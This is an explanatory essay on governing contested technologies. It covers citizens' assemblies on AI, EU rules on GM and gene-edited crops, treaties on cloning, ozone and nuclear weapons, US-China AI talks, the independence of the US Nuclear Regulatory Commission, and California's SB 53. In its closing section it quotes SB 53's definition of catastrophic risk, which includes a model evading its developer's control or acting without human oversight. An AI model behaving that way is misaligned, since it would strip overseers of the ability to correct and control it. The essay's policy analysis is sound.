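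Governments have been no more willing to commit to acting on the public's recommendations. In November 2026, about 150 Europeans chosen by lot gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, after discussions that included AI. The Commission said they would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. A university-organised assembly of 40 citizens in French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI in 2025 (EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026)). An Irish parliamentary committee has twice recommended a national assembly on AI, most recently in June 2026 (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)), but the government does not appear to have set one up. As of early December 2026, no public deliberation on AI appears to have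 bound a company or a government.

### Who asks, and who decides?

An assembly's organisers choose its question, and that choice can matter more than the answer. Meta says the forum's guiding questions were how AI agents should be used and where users see the most value in them. Someone who thinks companies should not release agents yet would have had trouble getting that onto the agenda. OpenAI chose the prompts that people judged. Defenders point out that outside academics and charities checked Stanford's briefing materials for balance, that Anthropic's participants wrote most of the statements they voted on, and that Danish panels wrote their own questions. These safeguards help protect against slanted evidence, but they all apply only after someone has picked the topic.

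A small group also can't give consent for everyone else. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that obeying an assembly would mean deferring blindly to unelected people whose views have moved away from the public's because they deliberated. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* makes a related objection to company constitutions. Its example is the use of Claude to help identify military targets, which it regards as a matter for legislatures, treaties and democratic publics. Lafont's objection is weak in Ireland's case, because the assembly only advised and every voter had a say. The residents who reviewed genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, likewise left the decision to an elected council. The objection is stronger against an AI company that consults a panel and then decides for itself, because neither voters nor elected representatives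 make the decision.

Governments can ignore consultation results they dislike. *Listened to, but not heard!* (2018), a study from the University of Copenhagen, found that parliamentary debates on GM food left out core public concerns, particularly that the food seemed unnatural. Defenders of consultation reply that taking part still builds trust in government. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, cites Taiwan, where trust rose from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020 as the government introduced new ways of consulting people online. But Taiwan also elected a new government in 2016 and handled the start of the Covid pandemic unusually well, so the consultations may have contributed little. Rowe et al. (2008), who evaluated GM Nation, describe the evidence for the claimed benefits of public engagement as scant, partly because hardly anybody evaluates it properly. A promise made in advance,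 such as a deadline for parliament to vote on the recommendations, would probably build more trust than another consultation.

Deliberation may also clarify a disagreement without removing it. The British dialogue on embryo research showed which reasons people found persuasive, and about one in eight members of the Irish assembly still wanted to keep the Eighth Amendment after five weekends of evidence. An assembly can still succeed in correcting factual mistakes and turning a vague dispute into a few definite options. A vote then has to settle the remaining disagreement, as it did in Ireland.

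In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a much larger assembly, drawn from the whole world and independent of AI companies and governments. They think companies and countries would slow AI development if each trusted its rivals to do the same. That trust would require inspections and a witness every side believes, and they want the assembly to be that witness. Such an assembly might show the US and Chinese governments what well-informed people want, though neither government appears to have promised to take its views into account.

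## What happens when countries disagree?

Ireland could settle its argument over the Eighth Amendment with a referendum because both sides voted in the same country. The United States and China have no common electorate, and neither would accept being outvoted by the other's citizens. Governments with different values have still found four main ways to deal with a dangerous technology. They can ban only the part that all of them oppose, or leave each country free to make its own rules. They can trade under an agreement that lets a country keep a product out if it gives acceptable reasons. Or they can strike a bargain in which each gives up one thing in return for another.

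### Europe's deadlock over modified crops

Countries in the European Union (EU) have been arguing about genetically modified (GM) crops for almost thirty years. A company that wants to sell GM seed needs EU-wide approval. Scientists assess the risks, the European Commission (the EU's executive) drafts a decision, and the member states vote on it.

The EU stopped approving new GM products in October 1998. The following June, Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg said they would block further approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing GM products. The EU adopted those rules in 2003, and the Commission approved a GM sweetcorn for import in May 2004.

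The member states still didn't agree. Approving or rejecting a crop takes a qualified majority, which now means at least 55% of the states (15 of 27) with at least 65% of the EU's population. If governments with 45% of the population favour a crop, 35% oppose it and 20% abstain, neither side has a qualified majority and the decision goes back to the Commission. The Commission said in 2015 that this had become the norm, and that it had been approving GM products without the states' support. The arrangement suited many governments, which could avoid offending either farmers or campaigners and let the Commission take the blame.

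The United States, Canada and Argentina, which export GM crops, took the EU to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Under the WTO's agreement on food safety and plant health, a country may choose how much risk to accept, but it must base its restrictions on a scientific risk assessment. If there is too little evidence for an assessment, it may impose provisional restrictions while it looks for more.

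In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the halt had caused "undue delay", both in general and for 24 of the 27 products in dispute. It also ruled against nine bans by six member states on crops that the EU had already approved. EU scientists had assessed those crops, and the six states had no risk assessment that supported a ban. The panel did not decide whether GM crops were safe, and it left the EU free to require approval before sale. The EU had to answer applications sooner, but it could still reject them if it had evidence of a risk.

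Countries that trade under such rules must accept the same list of reasons for restricting imports, even if their values differ, and the list favours some values over others. A government could argue before the panel that GM maize might harm butterflies, but it could not have won by arguing that the maize would ruin small farms or that people shouldn't move genes between species. Other WTO rules leave more room for moral objections. In 2014 the WTO's appeal judges accepted that the EU could restrict seal products to protect public morals, although they objected to how it applied the exceptions.

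### Letting each country decide

After the ruling, the Commission tried to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans on GM maize. In March 2009, 22 of the 27 member states voted against forcing them to do so, including governments that disagreed with one another about the maize itself.

A 2015 law gave EU countries a general right to opt out of growing GM crops. While the EU is considering a crop, a government can ask the company to exclude its country from the application. If the company refuses, the government can ban cultivation on grounds such as land-use planning, farm policy or social and economic effects, as long as its reasons don't contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk. Seventeen countries used the law in its first year, as did Wallonia, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Spain and Portugal kept growing the one GM maize that European farmers plant.

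Letting EU countries opt out of GM farming eased the dispute because governments that opposed it no longer had to claim new scientific evidence they didn't have. Spanish farmers could keep growing GM maize even though Austria still objected to it. The countries had agreed only on who should decide, but that was enough for the crops already being grown.

Letting countries ban GM crops at home did not end the deadlock over approving new ones. In 2017 the EU member states voted on two more kinds of GM maize and again failed to reach a majority either way. Some governments that had banned the crops at home still voted against allowing them elsewhere, so they were evidently concerned about more than their own fields. The law also didn't cover imports, such as the GM soya that European livestock eat in large quantities. The Commission proposed a similar right to opt out of GM food and animal feed,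 but the European Parliament rejected it by 577 to 75 in October 2015, largely because checks between member states would have damaged the single market.

### Gene-edited plants

Newer techniques can alter a plant's own DNA or add genes from plants it could breed with. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that plants made with newer methods of altering DNA fell under the GM rules. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) replaces that position with two categories:

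| | Category 1 | Category 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Which plants | Those that could also arise in nature or through ordinary breeding | All others made with the techniques covered |
| What the company must show | That the changes stay within limits on number, size and type | That the plant passes a risk assessment |
| Labels | On seed only | On seed and products |
| National ban on growing | Not under GM law | Allowed |
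| Organic farming | Prohibited | Prohibited |

A plant that has been edited to tolerate weedkiller or produce a known insecticide can't be in category 1, however small the change.

Council of the EU records show that in April 2026 six member states voted against the regulation on plants made with new genomic techniques (NGTs), and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. Inf'OGM, a French group that monitors GM crops, reports that the 18 governments in favour represented 66.59% of the EU's population. One more abstention, from a country the size of Sweden, would have blocked the regulation. Parliament approved it in June by 431 votes to 201 (Food Ingredients First's *NGT update*). The rules came into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028. The European Commission says the old GM rules cover these plants until then.

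The Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques* (2026) lists the opponents' reasons. Croatia and Hungary wanted every country to be free to ban cultivation of plants in both categories. Austria and Slovakia objected that shoppers would not see a label on category 1 food. Hungary added that the categories depend on how much of the DNA a breeder has changed and take no account of the plant's new properties or their possible risks.

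Supporters of the regulation can reply that a category 1 plant is equivalent to an ordinary one, and that laboratories sometimes can't tell them apart. This is a fair argument against border checks on flour, but a weaker one against a national ban on planting, since the regulation requires labels on the seed and a public register of varieties. The EU could have let countries opt out of growing category 1 plants too, but enough governments supported the regulation to overrule the rest.

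The losing side has gone to court. Slovakia filed one case, and a group including a German organic breeding association filed another, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Gerd Winter, a lawyer who drafted a complaint for eight companies and four farming associations, argues in taz's *Genetisch veränderte Pflanzen* that pollen will carry the edited genes into other farmers' crops. If that happens, a farmer's ability to grow crops without those genes will depend on what her neighbours plant. As of early December 2026, the courts do not appear to have ruled.

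### The cloning treaty that failed

Almost every government opposes cloning babies, but a disagreement about embryo research held up a treaty to ban it. In 2001 France and Germany asked the United Nations (UN) General Assembly to negotiate a ban on cloning babies only. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for research. They feared that a narrower treaty would imply that creating and destroying cloned embryos was acceptable. Britain and other countries that allowed such research would not accept a total ban. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question.

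In March 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". Opponents of cloning for research could read this as condemning all cloning, while more permissive governments could read it as condemning only some. Britain still voted against the declaration and said it would continue to allow cloning for research.

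The states all objected to cloned babies, but some preferred a complete ban to a partial one. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with many more members than the EU, did better with a smaller group of states. In 1998 it opened for signature a binding protocol against creating a human being genetically identical to another. Each country can define "human being" for itself, so countries that disagreed about embryos could sign the same ban. The Netherlands, for example, declared that the term meant somebody who had been born.

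### Paying countries to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty gave governments outside it a reason to join by barring members from trading CFCs, and later some products containing them, with non-members.

Suppose giving up CFCs would cost a country $5 billion, and losing this trade would cost it $1 billion for each treaty member. If the treaty has three members, staying out costs $3 billion, which is less than the cost of joining. Once it has six, staying out costs $6 billion and the country does better to join, which in turn raises the cost of staying out for the remaining countries.

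Trade restrictions alone might have forced poorer countries to pay for a problem that richer ones had mostly caused. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members created a fund to cover the added cost of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined soon afterwards. Donors and recipients did not have to agree on whether the money was aid or compensation, so each could describe it in their own way.

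The members also planned to revise the treaty. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, even for members that voted against. The original treaty required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s, but by 1992 the members had agreed to phase them out completely by 1996. Countries have now eliminated about 99% of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover by around 2040.

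This is the best record of any treaty discussed here, but the value disagreement was also the mildest. Everyone agreed that skin cancer was bad, and nobody defended spray cans as a matter of principle. Governments mainly disagreed about money, and American officials calculated that cutting CFCs would be worth the cost to the United States even if it acted alone. The treaty is strong evidence that money and trade can reconcile conflicting interests, but weaker evidence about countries that disagree over whether something is wrong.

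### The nuclear bargain

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, includes countries that disagree about right and wrong. The five that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 may keep them for now, while all other members promise never to acquire any. In return, those members keep the right to peaceful nuclear power, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that members don't turn fuel into bombs. A government declares its nuclear material. The inspectors take the total from their last visit, add what has arrived since, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what they measure. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agency tries to detect the loss of 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb, in time for other governments to respond.

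At first the inspectors looked mainly at sites that governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War they discovered that Iraq, a member, had been running a secret weapons programme. Since 1997 members have been able to sign a voluntary additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites.

President Kennedy said in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is probably part of the reason, but bombs are also expensive, and American allies such as Germany and Japan rely on the United States to protect them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

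Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an interest in stopping their neighbours from getting the bomb, and that was enough to make a treaty. But they have never agreed that five countries are entitled to nuclear weapons. In 2017, 122 governments adopted a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed country has joined it. A bargain between countries with different interests can last for decades even if one side thinks the terms are unjust, but that side's complaint gets stronger if the other side seems not to be keeping its promise.

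### Two names for one dialogue

When the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, visited Washington in September 2026, he and President Trump agreed that their governments would discuss the risks and benefits of AI and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. A Chinese spokesman called them the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reported that China's foreign ministry did not adopt the American wording but said it respected it.

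To warn each other of danger, the United States and China need to agree on what deserves a warning, but they don't need to agree on a name for the technology. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the White House had not specified which incidents would count, what information each side would share, or when the channel would open. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy analyst Paul Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to set a threshold for telling each other.

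The next talks were due by November. That month, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. As of early December, neither government appears to have published an account of a formal session.

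Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This would be a narrow common rule of the kind that failed for cloning. Both governments clearly have an interest in it, since neither wants a machine to start a war. But no written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Nobody has defined a "major" operation, and the wording would count an officer with only ten seconds to approve a machine's plan as involved. Compliance would also be harder to inspect than a stock of plutonium, which can be weighed, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a commander made a decision or just accepted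 a machine's.

The rivalry has continued alongside the talks. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the American government tightened its limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced AI chips, including chips they rent remotely, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. So far the two countries have agreed mostly on procedure and on a few outcomes that both want to avoid.

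The UN's efforts are broader but have even less power. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who summarise the evidence on AI each year without recommending policies, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither covers military uses. The Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, while Trump has said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The panel might do for AI what scientific reviews did for ozone, but the ozone scientists reported to governments that had already agreed to act on the evidence.

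### When one permissive country is enough

Countries can most easily set different rules for a technology when its effects stay where people use it. Maize pollen is heavy and mostly lands near the field, so maize grown in Spain has little effect on a farmer in Austria. Oilseed rape would be harder to contain, because its seeds survive in the soil for years and it breeds with wild plants. A law that lets countries make their own choices therefore works better for maize than for oilseed rape.

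With pollution, a permissive country does damage in proportion to how much it emits. If ten countries emit equal amounts of CFCs and nine stop, emissions fall by 90%. The tenth becomes a serious problem only if factories move there to escape the rules, which the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions were meant to prevent. But nine bans on mirror bacteria might achieve nothing, because a single release in the tenth country could spread everywhere.

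People also disagree about whether a policy's effects stay within one country. Most supporters of embryo research think Dutch policy is a matter for the Dutch, but someone who believes that an embryo is a person has no more reason to accept its destruction in Leiden than in London. In 1992, Irish voters kept the Eighth Amendment but added a guarantee that women could travel abroad, and for the next 25 years thousands of women went to England each year for abortions. Ireland could keep its principle in law and avoid much of the practical conflict because a permissive country was nearby.

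Some disagreements about AI can be settled within each country, while others affect everyone. Countries can set different rules for hiring software or for what a chatbot tells children, and the EU's AI Act already differs from American law. A company can follow the local rules in each place, much as a carmaker puts the steering wheel on the other side. This approach fails once a developer publishes a model that anyone can download. If such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, people everywhere would still be at risk even if every country but one banned it. Only a few countries can now train the most capable models, so an agreement between the United States and China could cover most of the danger without waiting for the rest of the UN. The two countries would have to reach it before the necessary chips and methods spread much further.

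## What keeps a regulator independent, and to whom does it answer?

International agreements and domestic safety rules both depend on officials who will enforce them even when their own government would rather they didn't. Many legislatures have therefore made it hard for politicians to overrule or dismiss regulators. This protection lets a regulator keep an unpopular promise. But the regulator also makes value choices, such as how much risk a reactor's neighbours should bear, even though nobody elected it to do so.

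### Why politicians give power away

Suppose inspectors find a fault in a reactor. Closing it for repairs would cost electricity customers $1 billion. Leaving it running would cause an expected $2 billion of harm, spread evenly over twenty years. Closing it is better, but a minister who faces an election in two years may count only the $200 million of harm expected before then. People who live nearby can foresee this, so they have little reason to believe a minister who promises to close unsafe reactors.

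The Italian political scientist Giandomenico Majone defended independent regulators in *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996). He argued that elected majorities don't last and can't bind their successors, so their long-term promises aren't credible, while officials who don't face election can make the same promises and be believed. Majone limited the argument to policies that aim to make people better off overall. He thought elected politicians should make decisions that mainly take from one group to give to another.

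Andreas Follesdal and Simon Hix replied to Majone in 2006 that most regulation both brings general benefits and creates winners and losers. A licence for the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa nuclear plant allows it to supply Tokyo with electricity but exposes Niigata to risk, so by Majone's own standard politicians should have a say in it. This is a strong objection to letting a regulator choose the limit on risk, but a weaker one to letting it decide whether a particular reactor meets that limit. Britain divides decisions about embryo research in roughly this way, with Parliament setting the 14-day rule and the HFEA judging each project. American nuclear law separates these decisions less clearly, because Congress left the NRC to decide what "adequate protection" means.

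### Protecting a regulator and checking it

| Device | How it works in the United States | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | NRC commissioners serve staggered five-year terms, and at most three of the five may come from one party | Of little use if the President can fire them |
| Separate funding | Companies pay most of the NRC's budget through fees, though Congress still approves the total | The agency may come to depend on the companies |
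| Published reasons | An agency must explain each rule it makes | Officials may leave out the real reason |
| Public comment | Anyone can object to a draft rule, and the agency must answer serious objections | Companies can afford more lawyers than households can |
| Judicial review | A court can overturn a rule that breaks the law or lacks a reasonable explanation | Judges rarely know the engineering |
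| Advisory committees | Outside experts give their own opinion, usually in public | The agency can ignore it |

Fixed terms and separate funding protect a regulator from politicians, while most other measures make it answer to the public and the courts. In 1981, for example, the American road safety agency scrapped a rule that new cars must have airbags or automatic seat belts. The Supreme Court overturned that decision in 1983 because the agency had never explained why it didn't just require airbags. The Court told the agency to give a better reason or reconsider, but didn't rule on whether airbags were worth the money.

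### How to tell whether an industry has captured its regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule costs each of 100 million customers $1 a year and brings ten companies $10 million each. Every company will hire lobbyists to defend the rule, but no customer will spend a day fighting it to save a dollar. Stigler pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not allowed any new major carrier to launch since 1938.

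His argument explains why capture is likely, but it makes capture too easy to allege. A rule that helps an industry may also help everybody else. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

1. Say what the public interest required, in a way that others could dispute.
2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted.
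3. Show that the industry meant to bring this about and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused it.

This is a much better test than whether officials once worked for the industry. But people who disagree about values will disagree at the first step. Someone who thinks reactors are too dangerous sees a quick licence as evidence of capture, while someone who worries more about coal smoke sees it as good administration. The test works best where nearly everyone wants the same thing, such as safe aeroplanes.

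### Three regulators that failed

From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe. In 1965 it decided not to publish a study suggesting that a reactor accident could do far more harm than it had estimated in 1957. Public hearings in 1972 and 1973 revealed that some of the commission's own experts doubted whether emergency cooling systems would work. In 1974 Congress found that separating licensing from the agency's other work was in the public interest. It gave safety to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy. The presidential commission on Three Mile Island reported in 1979 that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power until after the Fukushima accident.

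The Minerals Management Service leased the American seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and enforced safety rules. On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting the largest marine oil spill in American history. A national commission reported in January 2011 that the agency had put revenue ahead of safety and that its staff lacked the money and training to oversee deepwater drilling. No federal rule required the pressure test that the rig's crew misread on the evening of the explosion. Oil companies had resisted compulsory safety-management plans for years, which is evidence of capture, but presidents and Congresses of both parties had also kept the agency short of money. The government split the agency into three. The commission had recommended further changes, including a safety director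 with a fixed term.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a different weakness. It lets manufacturers' employees certify much of an aircraft on its behalf, because it could never hire enough engineers to do all the work. About 45 FAA staff oversaw a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and many FAA officials did not understand how powerful the software had become. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

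The Democratic staff of the House transportation committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts to suit the company. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents who did this certification work said they had felt undue pressure. Industry had lobbied for more delegation, and Congress passed a law encouraging it weeks before the first crash. This case comes closest to passing Carpenter and Moss's test. Delegation creates much the same conflict of interest as letting a company pay its own auditor. In December 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act on its behalf.

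### The cost of too much caution

Regulators can also fail by being too strict, as critics say the NRC has. According to President Trump's May 2025 order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the United States approved 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those approved since have entered commercial operation. Trump blamed the NRC, which he said guarded against the most remote risks and overlooked the harm from other sources of power. He also complained that the NRC charges applicants by the hour, so it collects more when it works slowly.

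The argument about other sources of power is serious. If coal-fired electricity killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, a large reactor that replaced coal that year would have prevented roughly 55 deaths. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that when Japan closed its reactors after Fukushima, higher electricity prices led people to heat their homes less, which caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014. Their study is strong evidence that closing reactors can kill people, but it doesn't show that the NRC's rules were the reason Americans built so few.

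The evidence is mixed on how much caution at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has held back American nuclear power. NuScale, which designs small reactors, spent about $500 million getting its first design through the NRC, and few start-ups could afford that. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that over half the rise in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" expenses such as supervising workers, though some of that supervision was probably a response to regulation. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, only partly because of safety rules. By 2018 the NRC had licensed 14 new reactors. Companies finished two and abandoned two in South Carolina after spending about $9 billion. They never seriously started on the other ten, mainly because natural gas had become cheap. Caution probably made American reactors more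 expensive, but a faster regulator would not have saved most of those projects.

### The NRC under new orders

Congress had already accepted part of the critics' case. In the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which passed by 88 to 2 in the Senate and 393 to 13 in the House, it told the NRC to regulate efficiently and not to limit nuclear power unnecessarily. Trump's order went further, giving the agency 18 months to finish rewriting its regulations and requiring it to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on renewals within a year. If a review overruns, a fee cap stops the NRC from charging for the extra hours. Congress had allowed 25 months for a new reactor, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

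In February 2026 the NRC announced that it would merge its licensing and inspection teams into three divisions, as POWER's *NRC Launches Major Reorganization as Licensing Deadlines and Reform Workload Intensify* (2026) reported. An NRC rule also lets companies reuse test data from reactors built for the Energy and Defense Departments. Critics feared this would bypass independent civilian review. The agency replied that it would still do its own reviews, and it added a clause saying that safety standards had not changed, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Congress created the NRC so that the officials promoting reactors would not also judge their safety. Reusing good data makes sense, but it means that the Energy Department, which promotes reactors, now supplies some of the evidence for those judgments.

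The NRC's new hearing rules apply to cases announced from 3 December 2026. The National Law Review (2026) describes three tracks, based on how complicated the application is. The NRC expects most contested cases to finish in about 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest in under six. Opponents must now name the legal requirement they think an application fails to meet. The NRC dropped two harsher proposals. One would have limited which non-lawyers could represent opponents, and the other would have made opponents argue the merits before they knew whether they would get a hearing.

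The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who proposed numerical safety goals in 1980, will lose several duties under a rule published on 17 November. The NRC will no longer have to send it applications to renew licences, and the committee will lose its regular review of the agency's safety research and its right to recommend a new rule and get an answer within 90 days. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December. The committee's chairman supports it. The NRC expects to save less than $400,000 a year, out of a budget of nearly $1 billion, which seems a poor reason to give up an independent check on its own research. The better argument for the change is that reviewing routine renewals takes experts away from unfamiliar designs.

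The agency has also lost many of its staff, falling from 2,957 in July 2024 to 2,477 in June 2026. These figures come from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), and are cited in Freedom Bunker's *The NRC Lost A Sixth Of Its Staff* (2026), an article that favours the changes. The NRC dismissed only four people, and nine in ten of those who left had retired or resigned. Most of the officials and outsiders the GAO asked were not worried about safety, though the GAO thought it too soon to say whether new methods had made up for the losses. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September, called on the agency to assess its staffing needs better.

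NRC Commissioner Bradley Crowell, worried about staff departures, told senators that the people leaving were the most experienced and that "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*. The NRC approved the first BWRX-300, a small reactor, in 14 months, four months early. But in EIN Presswire's *Chairman Capito Asks NRC Commissioners About ADVANCE Act Implementation and Increased Efficiency*, Crowell says the agency meets such targets because it is reviewing applications more or less one at a time. Reviewing several different designs at once will therefore be a better test of the agency.

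### Who can fire a commissioner?

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He said only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed a president to remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that restriction in 1935. Rebecca Slaughter, one of the two, sued.

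On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove anyone who uses it on his behalf. Voters then know whom to blame when officials use that power badly. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, listed nuclear energy among the matters that Congress and past presidents had deliberately kept at a distance from party politics.

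The ruling decided only the FTC's case, and the same day the court upheld protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank. But the law protects NRC commissioners with the same words that failed to protect Slaughter. Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes similar protections at other agencies as "on precarious legal footing". The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) treats the NRC's independence as already gone. Trump had fired one NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, before the ruling.

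### Democratic correction or lost judgment?

Supporters see the ruling as a correction. Caruso (2026), in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*, complains that FTC officials set policy with "no meaningful check on their power". That exaggerates, since courts and Congress could check them, but the complaint is partly justified for the NRC. Its commissioners chose the 0.1% in its safety goals themselves, and voters had no direct way to remove them for it.

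Presidential elections are a crude way to hold a regulator accountable, since hardly anyone chooses a President for his views on reactor hearings. Congress is also elected, and it chose to protect the commissioners and chose 25 months, whereas the President wanted 18.

The Regulatory Review argues that nuclear accidents are now more likely, because a short-staffed agency can no longer resist pressure to approve reactors quickly. Several years without an accident would not refute this prediction. The NRC's actions so far are mixed evidence of whether it can resist pressure. It proposed dropping the ALARA duty on radiation, much as the President wanted, but kept the scientific model that he had called unsound in his order. It softened its hearing rules after public comment and recently extended its review of a uranium enrichment plant in Tennessee. An agency that approves whatever it receives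 would not have acted this way, but most of these decisions carried little political risk, and no commissioner has yet had to vote against a reactor that the White House badly wanted.

Other safeguards are weaker than they look. A court can overturn an unlawful licence, but usually only after the NRC has granted it. The Regulatory Review predicts that insurers will raise premiums for careless operators, but premiums are so small that even doubling them would barely increase the cost of running a reactor.

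The ruling's supporters have the better argument about how much risk to allow, which is a value judgment that elected politicians should make and defend. Their argument is weaker on whether a particular reactor meets the standard, because a President who can fire a commissioner over one vote can change that decision without changing the rule. The two questions aren't fully separate, since deciding whether a reactor meets the standard also requires a judgment about how cautious an estimate to use. Presidential control also may not suit the industry, because a company that builds a reactor to run for decades under this President's rules may face another President and new commissioners before it finishes construction.

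Congress could restore some protection without limiting the President's power to remove anyone. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring more than a bare majority for an agency to act. At most three of the NRC's five commissioners may belong to one party, so if every reactor licence needed four votes, no party could approve one alone. The President could still fire the dissenters, but then the NRC could not license any reactors until the Senate confirmed their replacements.

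## Do these methods work for AI?

In the United States, a company needs a licence from the NRC to run a nuclear reactor but no licence to release an AI model. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory tests before release and powers to shut down dangerous systems, but the lawyer Jonathan Tam noted in late November 2026 that none of these proposals had become law. California, New York and the European Union have passed their own laws without first agreeing on what AI should value. These laws target some harms that nearly everyone opposes, and leave many of the harder judgments to companies, standards bodies or officials.

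### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025. A California State Assembly committee analysis called SB 53 "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

SB 53 deals mainly with "catastrophic risk" from models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

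- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

People with very different values can agree that these outcomes are bad, but legislators still had to make value choices about which harms the definition would cover. If a chatbot encouraged 200 users to kill themselves over a year, their deaths would not count as a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which seems to include lawful military use, however many people it killed. Job losses and discrimination don't count either. Other laws cover some of these harms, so leaving them out may be reasonable.

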